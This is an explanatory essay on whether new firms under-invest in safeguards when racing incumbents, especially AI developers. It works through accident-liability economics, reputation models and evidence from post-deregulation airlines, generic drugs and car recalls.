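# Do Market Entrants Under-Invest in Safeguards When Racing an Incumbent's AI Product?

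## What counts as an entrant, a safeguard and under-investment

A firm that enters a market usually competes against rivals who already have customers, a reputation and years of practice. Evidence on whether such newcomers spend too little on preventing accidents comes from industries as different as airlines and drugs. The question matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because companies are releasing general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, in quick succession, and a new product can reach a huge public before anyone knows much about its faults. OpenAI's ChatGPT had over 100 million users within two months of its launch, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), a scientific review by 96 experts chaired by Yoshua Bengio. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on insurance for developers of the most advanced models, claims that "competition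 is driving a race to the bottom" on catastrophic risk. A government could concentrate on new firms if they cause most of the trouble, but rules for newcomers alone would miss much of the problem if every firm in the market spends too little.

### Entrants and incumbents

An entrant is a firm newly selling in a given product market, and an incumbent is a firm already established there, regardless of the firm's age or its size in other markets. Google is the incumbent in online search, where a US court found that it holds a monopoly, but it was an entrant in chatbots, where ChatGPT had a head start. Chatbot makers may also be entering search. Bloomberg Law's *Google Saved From Breakup in Antitrust Case by AI Threat* (2025) reports that the judge in the search case considered chatbots a growing threat to Google's search engine, though not yet close to replacing it. Whether a firm is an entrant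 therefore depends on the date and on how the market is defined, and people can reasonably disagree about both in AI.

Business scholars also sort entrants by where they come from. Chen, Williams and Agarwal (2012) distinguish "diversifying" entrants, which already exist in another industry, from "de novo" entrants, which are start-ups created for the new one. Both kinds can become incumbents. In *Product Demography of De Novo and De Alio Firms*, which covers every optical disk drive shipped worldwide between 1983 and 1999, start-ups typically introduced drives with better technical features than diversifying firms did, but their drives generally stayed on the market for less time. The distinction probably matters for safety because a diversifying entrant has assets and a reputation to lose, while a start-up may have little of either.

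### The cost formula

A safeguard is any step a firm takes to make harm from its product less likely or less severe, when that step costs money or delays the product. An extra month of testing counts, and so does a filter that blocks dangerous requests to a chatbot.

Firms can spend too much on safeguards as well as too little, so economists look for the amount that makes the cost of safeguards and the cost of accidents, added together, as small as possible. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, a survey of the economics of accident law, gives the standard version. With s and H in place of Shavell's x and h, the total cost to everyone is

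s + p(s)H

where s is what the firm spends on safeguards, with delay converted into money, and H is the harm an accident would do to customers and bystanders alike. The term p(s) is the probability of an accident at that level of spending, which makes p(s)H the expected harm. The probability falls as s rises, but each further dollar lowers it by less than the one before. Call the best level s*. At s* the last dollar of safeguards prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm, or in symbols −p′(s*)H = 1, where p′ is the rate at which the probability changes with spending.

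The firm does a different sum. It minimises

s + p(s)L

where L is its loss at stake: the damages it can actually pay plus the future profit it would forgo after an accident. It stops spending where −p′(s)L = 1. If L equals H, the two sums are the same and the firm picks s* of its own accord. This is why a firm that must pay for all the harm it causes takes the optimal amount of care, a result that Shavell credits to a 1973 article by Brown. If L is below H, the firm stops at a point where another dollar would still have prevented more than a dollar of harm. That shortfall is under-investment.

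L can fall short because a party lacks the money to pay. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone with assets of $30,000 who faces a liability of $100,000 and treats it as a liability of $30,000. Lawyers call such a party judgment-proof. Shavell adds that a low L distorts the choice to take part in an activity, which for an entrant is the choice to enter, as well as the care taken in it. For example, an electricity company with assets of $100 million might build a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses, and then also skimp on its safety.

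To illustrate the size of the effect with invented numbers, suppose an accident would do $1 billion of harm and has a probability of 0.1/(1 + s), where s is spending on safeguards in millions of dollars. The probability is 10% with no spending and 5% with $1 million.

| Loss at stake, L ($m) | Safeguards the firm chooses ($m) | Chance of an accident | Total cost to everyone ($m) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
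| 1,000 | 9 | 1% | 19 |
| 360 | 5 | 1.7% | 21.7 |
| 160 | 3 | 2.5% | 28 |
| 40 | 1 | 5% | 51 |
| 10 | 0 | 10% | 100 |

The firm with $160 million at stake stops spending on safeguards at $3 million. One more dollar would prevent about $6 of expected harm, but the firm would bear only $1 of that harm itself. With $10 million at stake, the firm spends nothing, which is consistent with Shavell's proof that parties with low enough assets take no care.

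The table assumes strict liability, under which the firm pays after every accident it causes. Under a negligence rule, the firm pays only if its care fell below a standard set by the court. Shavell shows that the problem is milder under negligence. In the example, if the court set the standard at $9 million and L consisted entirely of damages, any firm with more than $250 million at stake would comply. The firm with $160 million would still rather be negligent, since spending $3 million and running the risk costs it a total of $7 million in expectation.

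L can also exceed H. A company that would lose its whole business over an accident that hurt nobody badly has reason to spend more than s*. Delay can have the opposite effect. A firm that tests for an extra month loses a month of sales and perhaps its place in the market, while customers who buy from a rival in the meantime lose much less. The firm's cost of waiting is then higher than the cost to society as a whole, so it may test too little even when L equals H.

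### Three claims that people often merge

The claim that entrants neglect safety could mean that they have more accidents than incumbents, spend less on safeguards than incumbents, or spend less on safeguards than would be best for everyone. Only the third is under-investment, and it does not follow from either of the others.

An entrant can spend the same amount on safeguards as the incumbent and have more accidents because its staff are still learning the work. In the formula, its p(s) is higher at every s. An entrant can also be right to spend less than the incumbent. A haulier with ten trucks has far less harm to prevent than one with a thousand, so its best safety budget is smaller.

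Comparing entrants with incumbents can also mislead in the opposite way, by hiding under-investment. Suppose the incumbent is the firm in the table with $360 million at stake, and the entrant is the one with $160 million. The entrant spends $2 million less than the incumbent, but the incumbent is already $4 million short of the best amount, and a study that only compared the two would not measure that shortfall. Even if such a study found no difference between them, both could be under-investing by the same amount. This matters in AI, where the usual worry is that a race pushes every firm to hurry.

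Each claim also needs its own kind of evidence. Comparing accidents requires good accident records, while comparing spending requires budgets, staff numbers or testing times, which firms have little reason to publish. The second edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that much of what AI developers know about safety problems during development and their models' results on internal tests stays undisclosed. Showing under-investment is harder still, because it requires estimating what the next dollar of safeguards would have prevented.

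### Why accident and recall counts are imperfect evidence

Because budget figures are unavailable, the natural substitute is to count accidents or recalls (withdrawals or corrections of products already on the market because of a defect). But these counts change for many reasons besides spending.

A new firm's bad safety record may come from its staff's inexperience, in which case a larger penalty for accidents might do less good than training or closer supervision.

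Exposure matters as much, meaning the miles, flights or users over which an accident could have happened. An entrant with 2 crashes in one million miles has a tenth of the crashes of an incumbent with 20 crashes in 40 million miles, but four times the crash rate. Even the rate misleads if one firm drives in city traffic and the other on motorways. When exposure is small, a firm's record depends mostly on luck. If a well-run airline has one serious accident per million flights and a new airline is ten times as dangerous, the new airline still has about a 37% chance of completing its first 100,000 flights without a serious accident.

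Then somebody has to notice the accident and report it. A firm that logs every fault will look less safe than one that logs few. AI has a large gap in reporting. Bengio and colleagues write that the lack of incident reporting and monitoring makes it hard to judge how well current practices reduce risk, or how consistently companies apply them.

Recalls are harder to interpret than accidents because a voluntary recall is itself a safeguard: the firm pays to fix a product before it hurts more people. Many recalls might mean careless design or a firm that looks hard for defects and admits them, and no recalls might mean an excellent product or a firm that isn't looking. Recalls that a regulator orders are somewhat clearer, but they depend on how closely the regulator watches, and it may well watch newcomers more closely than firms it has known for years.

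Counts are still useful. They come closest to measuring care when the researcher can adjust for exposure and experience, and when the event, such as a fatal crash, is hard for a firm to hide.

### What the International AI Safety Reports found

The 2025 report gives reasons to expect AI developers to under-invest in safeguards, starting with their costs. Bengio gives an estimate of $40 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4, compared with a few cents for answering a single query. In a market with high upfront costs and low costs per query, the leader can quickly capture most of the customers and the runner-up may get little, so a developer who could take the lead by cutting back on testing has a strong incentive to do so.

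The report states that "direct studies of safety investment in the AI market are currently lacking." It therefore relies largely on inference from economic theory and work on other subjects. Its citations include articles on labour and pollution standards under trade competition, two works on digital platforms, an article on airline safety and a mathematical model of an AI race. These sources give reasons, some of them good, to suspect under-investment, but none measures what an AI company spends on safeguards.

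Bengio also raises two points that make it harder to single out entrants. Releasing a risky model could damage users' trust and the company's reputation, so developers may have more reason to invest in safety than short-term competition suggests. And a company that critical sectors depend on may take more risks if it expects the government to rescue it. Bengio considers the evidence for this effect mixed, but the concern is about the biggest incumbents.

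The 2026 edition makes much the same argument, with similar support. Bengio and colleagues write that private companies have less incentive to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and that a developer who holds back a model for more testing risks losing customers to less cautious rivals. The works they cite here are mostly on pollution, tobacco and finance, along with models of AI races. The most directly relevant is a review of technical safety research at AI companies. Bengio and colleagues also report that 12 companies published or updated plans in 2025 for managing the risks of more capable models. But a plan is weak evidence of spending, and they found little evidence of how well the industry's voluntary measures work over the long term. Their argument is also about competition among developers in general, so it bears much more on whether the whole market under-invests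 than on whether entrants do worse than incumbents.

Later theory addresses AI more directly, and not all of it reaches the same conclusion. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a supply chain in which one company provides a language model and several competing firms build products on it. Spending on safety training by the provider and the firms reduces the chance of an accident, with diminishing returns, much as in the cost formula. Each firm's profit rises when its own costs, including accidents, fall and when its rivals' costs rise. A firm that invests in safety therefore avoids accidents and also takes business from its rivals. Tsoy finds that the competing firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's joint profit.

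The provider may under-invest because the fees it negotiates with each firm for using the model do not fully repay it for the value its safety work creates.

The joint-profit benchmark is far from s*, however. The accident costs in Tsoy's model are those the firms bear, such as lost reputation and regulatory penalties, so they belong to L and exclude any harm to third parties that the firms don't have to pay for. Tsoy also sets catastrophic risks aside. The competing firms all start with the same costs, so the model has no entrant to compare with an incumbent.

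## What a firm stands to lose in an accident

An entrant may take less care than an incumbent partly because an accident may cost it less. A start-up may have little future profit to lose and little money to pay damages. But some AI start-ups have very high valuations to lose, and a newcomer trying to build a reputation may be more careful than a firm that already has one.

### Future profit as collateral

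In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) asked why a firm would keep quality high when customers cannot check it before they buy and no court enforces the firm's promises. In their model, the firm keeps its promises as long as the future profit it would lose by cheating exceeds the one-time gain from cutting quality. They assume that customers share information freely, so a firm that cheats one customer loses them all. Even losing every customer does not deter a firm if competition has pushed the price down to cost, because it has no future profit to lose, so the price has to include a premium above cost.

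Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, worked out how large the premium must be, in a model that the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published in revised form three years later. The lowest price at which cheating does not pay is

c + r(c − c₀)

where c is the cost of making the good product, c₀ is the cost of the worst product the firm could get away with selling, and r is the interest rate over the time between one sale and the next. Suppose the good product costs $100 to make, the worst one costs $60, and r is 10%. The price then has to be at least $104. A firm that sells the bad product at that price makes $44 once and loses its customers. An honest firm makes $4 on this sale and on every later one, and at 10% interest that stream of profit is also worth $44 today. If competition pushed the price down to $101, the honest stream would be worth only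 $11, while cheating would still bring in $41.

Safety is a hard case for this mechanism. Shapiro gives safety features as an example of quality that customers may not observe even after buying the product. If they discover the true quality only one time in ten, the premium has to be ten times as large, and the price in the example rises to $140. Rare accidents probably fit this description well. A chatbot's users will notice clumsy answers within days, but nearly all of them could miss a fault that causes serious harm once in a million conversations.

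An entrant starts with no premium to lose. In Shapiro's model, customers pay a new firm only the price of the worst product, $60, because otherwise "fly-by-night" firms could enter, sell bad products at a high price and leave. An entrant that makes the good product loses $40 on its first sale and recovers the loss through later premiums. Word of mouth may also be weaker for a small firm. Klein and Leffler note that a large firm's customers are more likely to have friends who also bought from it, so a large firm can't cheat for as long before people notice.

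An entrant's incentive to maintain quality therefore depends largely on the future sales it expects. Klein and Leffler observe that a firm with growing demand has more future profit to lose than one of the same size with flat sales, so a smaller premium is enough to keep it from cutting quality. A firm that knows it is about to close has no future sales to protect and will cut quality however large the premium. A start-up that runs out of money can go from expecting growth to expecting closure in a few months.

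Klein and Leffler also show that money a firm cannot get back, such as spending on advertising or specialised machinery, works like collateral, because the firm earns a return on it only while customers keep buying. Incumbents have usually spent more of this money. But an AI developer that trains its own model also has a large sunk cost, and it would probably struggle to recover much of it by selling a model nobody trusted.

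### What a firm can pay in damages

Concern for its reputation gives a firm less reason to protect people who are not its customers. If a criminal uses a chatbot to defraud someone, the victim may have no business to take elsewhere. Liability can give the firm a reason to protect such people, but it works less well if the firm is judgment-proof, meaning it has too few assets to pay the damages it could owe. Shavell proved that under strict liability, a party takes no care if its assets are below a certain level, and above that level its care rises with its assets.

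If we ignore future profit for now, a firm's loss at stake is the damages it can pay. Suppose an accident would do $100 million of harm, and a safeguard costing $0.8 million would cut its probability from 2% to 1%. The safeguard prevents $1 million of expected harm, so society gains if the firm buys it. But the firm saves only 1% of its own loss at stake, so it buys the safeguard only if that loss exceeds $0.8 million ÷ 0.01, or $80 million. An incumbent with $1 billion would have to pay for the full $100 million of harm, so it buys the safeguard. An entrant with $30 million can lose no more than $30 million, so it doesn't buy the safeguard, which would save it only $0.3 million in expectation.

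The result changes with the size of the harm. In every row of the table below, the safeguard costs 0.8% of the harm and cuts the probability of an accident from 2% to 1%, so it is worth buying from society's point of view.

| Harm from an accident | Cost of the safeguard | Loss at stake needed to buy it | Entrant with $30m | Incumbent with $1bn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $10m | $0.08m | $8m | Buys | Buys |
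| $100m | $0.8m | $80m | Does not buy | Buys |
| $1bn | $8m | $800m | Does not buy | Buys |
| $10bn | $80m | $8bn | Does not buy | Does not buy |

The two firms make different choices only for harms between about $37.5 million and $1.25 billion, because both can pay for smaller harms and neither can pay for a catastrophe. So if limited means were the only problem, a rule that applied only to entrants would help with medium-sized accidents but not with the incumbent's neglect of the largest ones.

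The boundaries are less sharp when a firm can buy safeguards a little at a time, as it can with testing. Suppose the accident probability is again 0.1/(1 + s), with s in millions of dollars, and the harm is $10 billion. The best level of spending is about $31 million, which lowers the accident probability to about 0.3%. The incumbent spends $9 million and has a 1% chance of an accident, while the entrant spends about $0.7 million and has a 5.8% chance. The entrant is still more dangerous, but the incumbent spends less than a third of what it should.

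Shavell's model treats care as effort that does not use up the firm's money. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* (MacMinn, 2002) contrasts this with the case where care costs cash. A firm that pays cash for safeguards has slightly more reason to buy them, since victims can't claim money it has already spent. In the $100 million example, this lowers the entrant's threshold only from $80 million to $79.2 million, because the accident risks are so low.

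### AI start-ups with very high valuations

The $30 million entrant is not much like the best-known AI start-ups, whose valuations far exceed their cash. A valuation is roughly what investors think a company's future profits are worth today, so any fall in valuation that an accident would cause is part of what the firm stands to lose.

A start-up might be valued at $50 billion and have $2 billion in cash. If an accident wiped out a tenth of that valuation, the owners would lose $5 billion. The prospect of that loss is enough to make the start-up buy the safeguard in every row of the table except the last, and the loss is five times everything the $1 billion incumbent has. For most accidents, being young and unprofitable does not make such a company judgment-proof.

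But a firm's valuation gives it a less reliable reason to be careful than its cash does. The valuation matters only if investors expect an accident to hurt the business, and an accident that harmed outsiders might not drive many customers away. Victims also can't count on the valuation to cover their damages. The firm could try to sell new shares to pay them, but the share price would probably be falling just when the claims came in.

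The same valuation also makes delay expensive. Suppose a month of extra testing would lower the probability of that $5 billion loss by one percentage point, which is worth $50 million to the owners. If arriving a month later would reduce the start-up's valuation by 1%, the owners would lose $500 million by waiting, so they would release the product early despite having billions at stake in an accident.

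Many AI entrants are also much smaller. A company that builds a medical or legal product on another firm's model may well resemble the entrant with $30 million. But Google entered the chatbot market with the assets and reputation of a huge search business, so it arguably had more to lose than the incumbent. In theory, firms with little at stake take less care, but whether entrants have less at stake than incumbents depends on the market.

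### Building a name and coasting on one

An accident can also cost a newcomer more than the harm it causes. If an accident that did $5 million of harm would put a start-up worth $200 million out of business, the start-up has reason to overspend on safeguards. An incumbent with dozens of products and loyal customers might survive the same accident with little damage. It could even save money for a while by lowering its standards, since customers would keep trusting its name.

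*Does a Minimum Quality Standard Always Reduce the Price of High Quality* (Panzar and Savage, 2011) presents a model in which each firm's production costs rise or fall at random. An established firm whose costs rise may deliver low quality at its usual high price, because customers won't find out until later. A firm without a reputation whose costs fall may deliver high quality at a low price, hoping to charge more next time. The paper gives the example of restaurants, where some famous places are in decline and some unknown ones are about to become famous. On average, firms with a good name in the model are somewhat worse than their reputation, and firms without one are somewhat better than theirs.

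All sellers have less incentive to provide quality when customers are slow to reward it. Shapiro (1982), in *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation*, showed that if sellers choose their quality once and for all, and customers' expectations turn out to be correct, quality must be lower than it would be if customers were perfectly informed. An entrant that plans to build a reputation still has to wait for customers to notice its quality, and it may not have enough money to wait long.

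Rhee and Haunschild (2006), in *The Liability of Good Reputation*, found that carmakers with better reputations for quality suffered a larger market penalty after recalls in the United States. Customers seem to punish a disappointment more when they expected better, which counts against the idea that a good reputation lets a firm take less care. But Rhee and Haunschild measured the penalty itself, and a carmaker could still underestimate a large penalty when setting its safety budget.

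Rhee (2009), in *Does Reputation Contribute to Reducing Organizational Errors*, used recalls in the US car industry to study product defects. The study found some support both for the idea that a poor reputation pushes a carmaker to improve and for the idea that a good reputation motivates it to avoid mistakes. The relationship between reputation and defects was an upside-down U, with carmakers of middling reputation doing worst. The result for carmakers with poor reputations is consistent with a firm working to build its name. However, a firm with a poor reputation differs from one that customers have never heard of, so the evidence on entrants is indirect. Carmakers with different reputations may also differ in how hard they look for defects.

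### How much a crash costs an airline

If accidents destroy a lot of future profit, share prices should fall sharply after them. Airlines are a good test because a fatal crash is public within hours and investors can react the next day. Rose (1991) reviewed the research in *Fear of Flying* and found only modest penalties.

Rose describes a study in which Borenstein and Zimmerman examined 62 fatal accidents with passengers on board between 1962 and 1985. The airline's shares fell an average of about 1.3% on the first trading day and 1.5% over two days, or about $12 million in 1990 dollars. Mitchell and Maloney looked separately at 34 crashes involving pilot error, where the airline was more clearly to blame, and found a larger fall of about 2.3% over two days, or $31 million. They estimated that higher insurance premiums explained a third to a half of the loss. Because airlines typically carry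 extensive insurance, Rose thinks most of the fall reflects expected future losses and little of it reflects the immediate bill for the crash.

Airline passengers came back quickly after accidents. Borenstein and Zimmerman found that accidents had virtually no effect on demand in the years they studied before the US government deregulated the industry in 1978. For 13 accidents between 1978 and 1985, they estimated that an airline lost the equivalent of 10% to 15% of one month's traffic, mostly within two months, but this estimate was barely distinguishable from zero.

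Rose points out that these numbers, which seem to count against the reputation model, are ambiguous. Passengers know that flying carries some risk, so they may learn little from a single crash about whether an airline is more dangerous than they thought. They could reasonably keep flying with it and still abandon an airline that had plainly neglected safety. In that case the fear of losing passengers might keep airlines careful, and researchers would rarely observe the full penalty because few airlines would risk it. Alternatively, passengers may forget crashes or not know how to compare airlines' safety records. Researchers can't distinguish these explanations by measuring the reaction to crashes, and the averages don't show whether a new airline loses more than an old one.

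Aircraft manufacturers' losses varied more. After a McDonnell Douglas DC-10 crashed in Chicago in 1979, killing 273 people, the manufacturer lost about 10% of its market value in four days. It lost another 10% when the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded every DC-10. When another DC-10 crashed at Sioux City in 1989, early reports blamed the plane's design, but McDonnell Douglas shares moved in line with the market. About one in three travellers who booked in the first two weeks avoided the plane, though bookings had nearly recovered by the eighth week. Rose suggests that investors in 1979 may have been reacting more to the regulator than to a loss of customer trust. How much a company stands to lose may therefore depend heavily on whether a government can take its product off the market.

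A percentage loss that seems small for an airline could be a large sum for an AI company. A 1.3% fall would cost the start-up with the $50 billion valuation $650 million, easily enough to justify the $0.8 million safeguard. AI investors might not react as airline investors do, however. A start-up that sells one product could lose far more, while one whose investors care mainly about its next model's capabilities could lose almost nothing.

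### Thin margins, debt and price competition

The reputation model also implies that firms with thin profit margins will take less care, because they have less future profit to protect. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, tested this on 35 large US airlines from 1957 to 1986 by comparing each airline's accident rate with its operating margin (profit before interest and tax, as a share of revenue) in the previous year. Using the previous year's margin matters because accidents themselves reduce profit.

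A margin 5 percentage points higher was associated with about 5% fewer accidents. The estimate is only borderline statistically significant, and the effect is small in absolute terms. For an airline with the average accident rate of the early 1980s, a margin 7.6 points higher would mean 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. The estimated effect on fatal accidents was larger, with a 5-point higher margin associated with over 15% fewer, but it was less precise because fatal accidents are rare.

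Bad managers might make an airline both unprofitable and unsafe, so Rose compared each airline with itself at different times, which removes any lasting differences in the quality of management. The relationship between financial trouble and accidents became stronger. That makes it more likely that the trouble leads to the accidents, although a change that hurt profits and safety together, such as the arrival of an incompetent chief executive, could still produce the same pattern.

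The effect appeared mainly among the smaller airlines, and the largest showed no clear effect. Rose's estimates imply that, for the smaller airlines, a margin 5 points higher goes with roughly 10% to 13% fewer accidents. There were too few accidents to be confident that small and large airlines differed, so Rose also examined reports of incidents, which are hazardous events short of an accident, from 1981 to 1986. Those reports showed a clear difference. Rose suggests that the FAA may watch the biggest airlines more closely, or that those airlines may find it easier to raise money. Entrants are often small, so this gives some reason to worry about them, but even the "small" airlines in the study were among the larger ones in the industry, and many were not new.

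Rose could not tell why low profits went with more accidents. An airline with low profits might be short of cash for maintenance, be so close to bankruptcy that limited liability protects its owners from the cost of a crash, or expect little future profit to protect. The reason matters for AI because a start-up with plenty of investors' money could make large losses without being short of cash or close to bankruptcy, and its current margin would then be a poor guide to how much care it takes.

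Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam (2017), in *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures*, found that firms with more debt, or a higher risk of financial distress, were more likely to have a recall and had more frequent and more severe ones. Their tests included two events that cut the cash flow of whole industries for reasons outside the firms' control. They also found that firms with more debt due at the onset of the financial crisis went on to have more recalls. A firm's poor products are unlikely to have caused the crisis, so this is stronger evidence that financial pressure makes products less safe than a simple correlation would be. It doesn't show how much the firms cut from their safety budgets.

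The effect of debt on safety may depend on how effectively lenders can enforce repayment, so the same amount of debt may have different effects in different countries. *Debt enforcement, financial leverage, and product failures*, which compares China and the United States, reports that where enforcement is effective, firms in distress invest too little and have more product failures. Where enforcement is weak, it finds that highly indebted firms tend to invest more and have fewer failures.

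Price competition can reduce margins even for firms with no debt. Ball, Shah and Wowak (2018), in *Product competition, managerial discretion, and manufacturing recalls in the U.S. pharmaceutical industry*, studied a market that the government had deliberately made easier to enter. A 1984 US law lets a company sell a generic copy of an existing drug by showing that it is equivalent to the original, without repeating the lengthy clinical trials. Ball and colleagues compared the amount of competition each firm's products faced with the firm's recalls for manufacturing problems. The data covered 939 recalls at 64 firms, according to Medical Xpress' *Price competition for generic drugs linked to increase in manufacturing-related recalls* (2018).

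Severe recalls, over which managers have little discretion, were more common where there was more competition. Generic manufacturers cannot change a drug's design, but they can save money on how they make it. Shah suggested to Medical Xpress that they might hire less experienced workers, service their machines less often or buy cheaper ingredients. The study did not observe those decisions, and firms that choose crowded markets could differ from others in ways that also affect quality. The study also covers competition as a whole, and a firm that has sold a drug for 20 years faces the same price pressure as one that arrived last month. The results therefore support the concern about under-investment across a market better than the concern about entrants in particular.

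For less severe problems, where managers have more choice about whether to announce a recall, Ball and colleagues found that competition was associated with fewer recalls. If competition had only made drugs worse, recalls for both severe and less severe problems should have increased. One explanation is that managers under pressure kept quiet about the problems they could hide. Combining the two types of recall would have hidden part of the decline in quality.

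Financial pressure may also affect when a company issues a recall. Xie (2021), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Disclosure Timing*, linked the timing of vehicle safety recalls to when companies' debts fall due, but found no such pattern in the timing of the US road safety regulator's own investigations. A carmaker with a large repayment coming up might therefore have a clean record for a few months while owners keep driving cars it knows are defective.

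## Inexperience and fast growth in new airlines and trucking firms

Inexperience can make a new firm more dangerous than an established one, even if it has just as much to lose and spends just as much on safeguards. Few emergencies have tested its procedures, so it may not know where they fail. Fast growth makes this worse. An airline that doubles its fleet in a year has to hire and train many pilots and mechanics at once, and its experienced staff have to supervise the newcomers while looking after twice as many aircraft.

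In the earlier example of an accident that does $1 billion of harm, suppose inexperience doubles the probability of an accident from 0.1/(1 + s) to 0.2/(1 + s), where s is spending on safeguards in millions of dollars. The best amount for an experienced firm is $9 million, which gives it a 1% chance of an accident. An entrant that spends the same amount has a 2% chance. The best amount for the entrant is about $13 million, which still leaves a 1.4% chance. So an entrant that takes the right amount of care can have a worse record than the incumbent, and one that only matches the incumbent's budget may be under-investing. This assumes that the entrant knows how to spend the extra money well, which an inexperienced firm may not.

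Airlines and trucking are useful for studying this effect because the US government opened both industries to new firms around 1980 and kept records of their crashes.

### The airlines that started after 1978

Dozens of new airlines appeared after deregulation in 1978. *Aviation Deregulation and Safety in the United States* (Savage, 1999) traces the early concern about them to the 1982 crash of an Air Florida jet in Washington and attributes the crash partly to poor certification of the airline's pilots.

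In *Airline Safety*, Barnett and Higgins (1989) measured the chance that a passenger on a randomly chosen flight would die in a crash. For 1979 to 1986, that chance was one in 11.8 million on established US airlines and one in 870,000 on a group of 19 jet airlines that had started since deregulation. They calculated that the newcomers' extra risk had cut the recent improvement in domestic jet safety by nearly half.

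Yet only 3 of the 19 newcomers had any passenger deaths, each in a single crash. The calculated risk is so high because the newcomers carried relatively few passengers. The difference was statistically significant, and with two similar crashes instead of three, the newcomers' risk would have been a third lower but still several times that of the established airlines. But three crashes are too few to show whether all 19 airlines were somewhat dangerous or a few were very dangerous.

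Researchers who counted accidents of every kind mostly found no such gap. Rose reviewed three of these studies, all from 1989. Kanafani and Keeler compared 25 entrants with 20 established airlines over 1982–85 and found that entrant status did not significantly help explain accident rates. Oster and Zorn found no significant difference on five of six safety measures for 1979–85, including total accidents per departure. Evans studied 105 airlines and estimated that entrants had less than half the accident rate of established airlines, other things equal. Evans thought closer attention from regulators might explain their lower rate.

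Oster and Zorn's own data contain the same conflict, however. The newer jet airlines had 0.90 fatal accidents per million departures, compared with 0.22 for the older airlines.

### Why fatal and total accident rates disagree

Part of the answer is that fatal accidents are a small share of the total. *Aviation Safety* (1996), a report by the General Accounting Office, which audits the US government for Congress, explains that officially an accident can be anything from a crash that kills everyone to an event in which one person breaks a bone. In the early 1980s, the airlines in Rose's study averaged about 3.4 accidents of all kinds per million departures. Oster and Zorn found a gap of 0.68 fatal accidents per million, which would raise that total by only about 20%. Accident rates varied so much among the entrants that a study of 25 of them could easily miss a difference of that size. A study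 could therefore find "no significant difference" in total accidents even if there was a real difference in fatal ones. This doesn't account for Evans' finding that entrants did better.

Oster and Zorn sort accidents by cause. A more experienced crew would probably prevent fewer of the accidents caused by bad weather or unfastened seat belts than of those that start with a pilot's mistake. For pilot error alone, they found that the newer airlines had 0.60 accidents per million departures and the largest established airlines had 0.16.

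Rose found a similar split in the study of 35 large airlines. Airlines with more years of operation had fewer fatal accidents and fewer incidents, other things equal. The effect on total accidents was weak at most, and it disappeared once Rose controlled for each airline's average accident rate. So learning by experience seems to reduce fatal accidents, even if it does little to reduce total accidents.

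The choice of which airlines to call entrants also matters, because one small airline can dominate the average. World Airlines had two accidents in 1981–85, a rate of more than 51 per million departures because it flew so little. Researchers usually classed it as an entrant, but it had run charter flights before deregulation and was new only to scheduled service, so its accidents are weak evidence about inexperience. Kanafani and Keeler counted Southwest as an entrant and Pacific Southwest as established, although both had previously flown within a single state. They also counted Braniff and Continental as entrants after their bankruptcies.

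Low-cost airlines do not necessarily have more accidents. Learmount's *Study highlights superior strategy and organisation* describes a San Jose State University study of the largest US airlines from 2000 to 2004. The low-cost airlines had 2.38 accidents per million departures, compared with 4.98 for the main airlines and 3.91 for regional ones. They also had fewer than half as many incidents per departure as the main airlines. Flores, who presented the study, credited the low-cost airlines' simpler organisations and their choice to fly a single type of modern jet. An airline with only one type of aircraft has less to teach its pilots and mechanics, which might partly make up for inexperience. But the study covered only the top four low-cost airlines, which had survived long enough to become large, so it is better evidence about the low-cost business model than about new firms.

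### New airlines in the early 1990s

GAO studied a later group of new airlines, the 79 that had five or fewer years of experience at some point between 1990 and 1994. They had 0.60 accidents per 100,000 departures, compared with 0.36 for established airlines.

Those averages exaggerate the gap because the two groups have different mixes of airlines. Among established airlines, commuter airlines, which mostly fly small aircraft, had more accidents per departure than large airlines. Commuter airlines made up 86% of the new airlines' departures but only 34% of the established airlines'. The table therefore gives an "expected" number of accidents, incidents and enforcement actions, which is the number the new airlines would have had at the rates of established airlines of the same kind. Enforcement actions are the steps the FAA takes when it suspects that an airline has broken the rules.

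| New airlines, 1990–94 | Accidents | Expected | Incidents | Expected | Enforcement actions | Expected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large | 4 | 0.9 | 34 | 15 | 190 | 23 |
| Commuter | 9 | 8.6 | 142 | 108 | 130 | 116 |
| All | 13 | 9.5 | 176 | 123 | 320 | 139 |

The new airlines had 13 accidents, when about 9.5 would be expected if they were as safe as established airlines of the same kind. Even with equal safety, they would have 13 or more about one time in six, so the overall accident gap could easily be due to chance.

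The commuter airlines show almost no gap. The large airlines' four accidents are harder to dismiss, since chance alone would produce that many only a little over 1% of the time. But only three airlines had those accidents, and singling out the worse of two groups after seeing the results makes a chance finding more likely. Five of the new airlines' 13 accidents were fatal, compared with 40 of the other 188 accidents in the period. This resembles the pattern from the 1980s, when newcomers did worst on fatal accidents, though five is again a very small number.

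The result for incidents is firmer because there were many more of them. The new airlines had 43% more incidents than expected, a gap too large to attribute to chance if incidents are independent. But the incidents were concentrated in a minority of firms. According to Flight Safety Foundation's *Report Says Lapses in Oversight of New Airlines Illustrate "Long-standing Problems"* (1997), the Department of Transportation pointed out that 41 of the 79 new airlines had no accidents or incidents, and another 17 had one incident. Many of these airlines made few flights, so a clean record is weak evidence of safety, but the average is still a poor description of the typical new airline.

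Savage made a similar comparison of jet airlines for 1991–95 and found that the newcomers had about 50% more accidents and incidents per departure. They also had more near midair collisions, which may partly reflect where they flew. But their pilots had fewer recorded deviations, at 1.48 per 100,000 departures against 2.46, which is hard to explain if inexperienced pilots were the main problem. Savage roughly estimated that the newcomers' higher accident rate caused 1.3 extra deaths a year nationwide, a small total because new airlines flew a small share of all flights.

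The enforcement figures look worst, with 190 actions against new large airlines when 23 would be expected. But the FAA inspected those airlines about three times as often per departure, and more inspections will find more violations. Per inspection, the new large airlines faced about two and a half times as many actions as established ones. Ten airlines accounted for 141 of the 190 actions.

### Trouble after the first year

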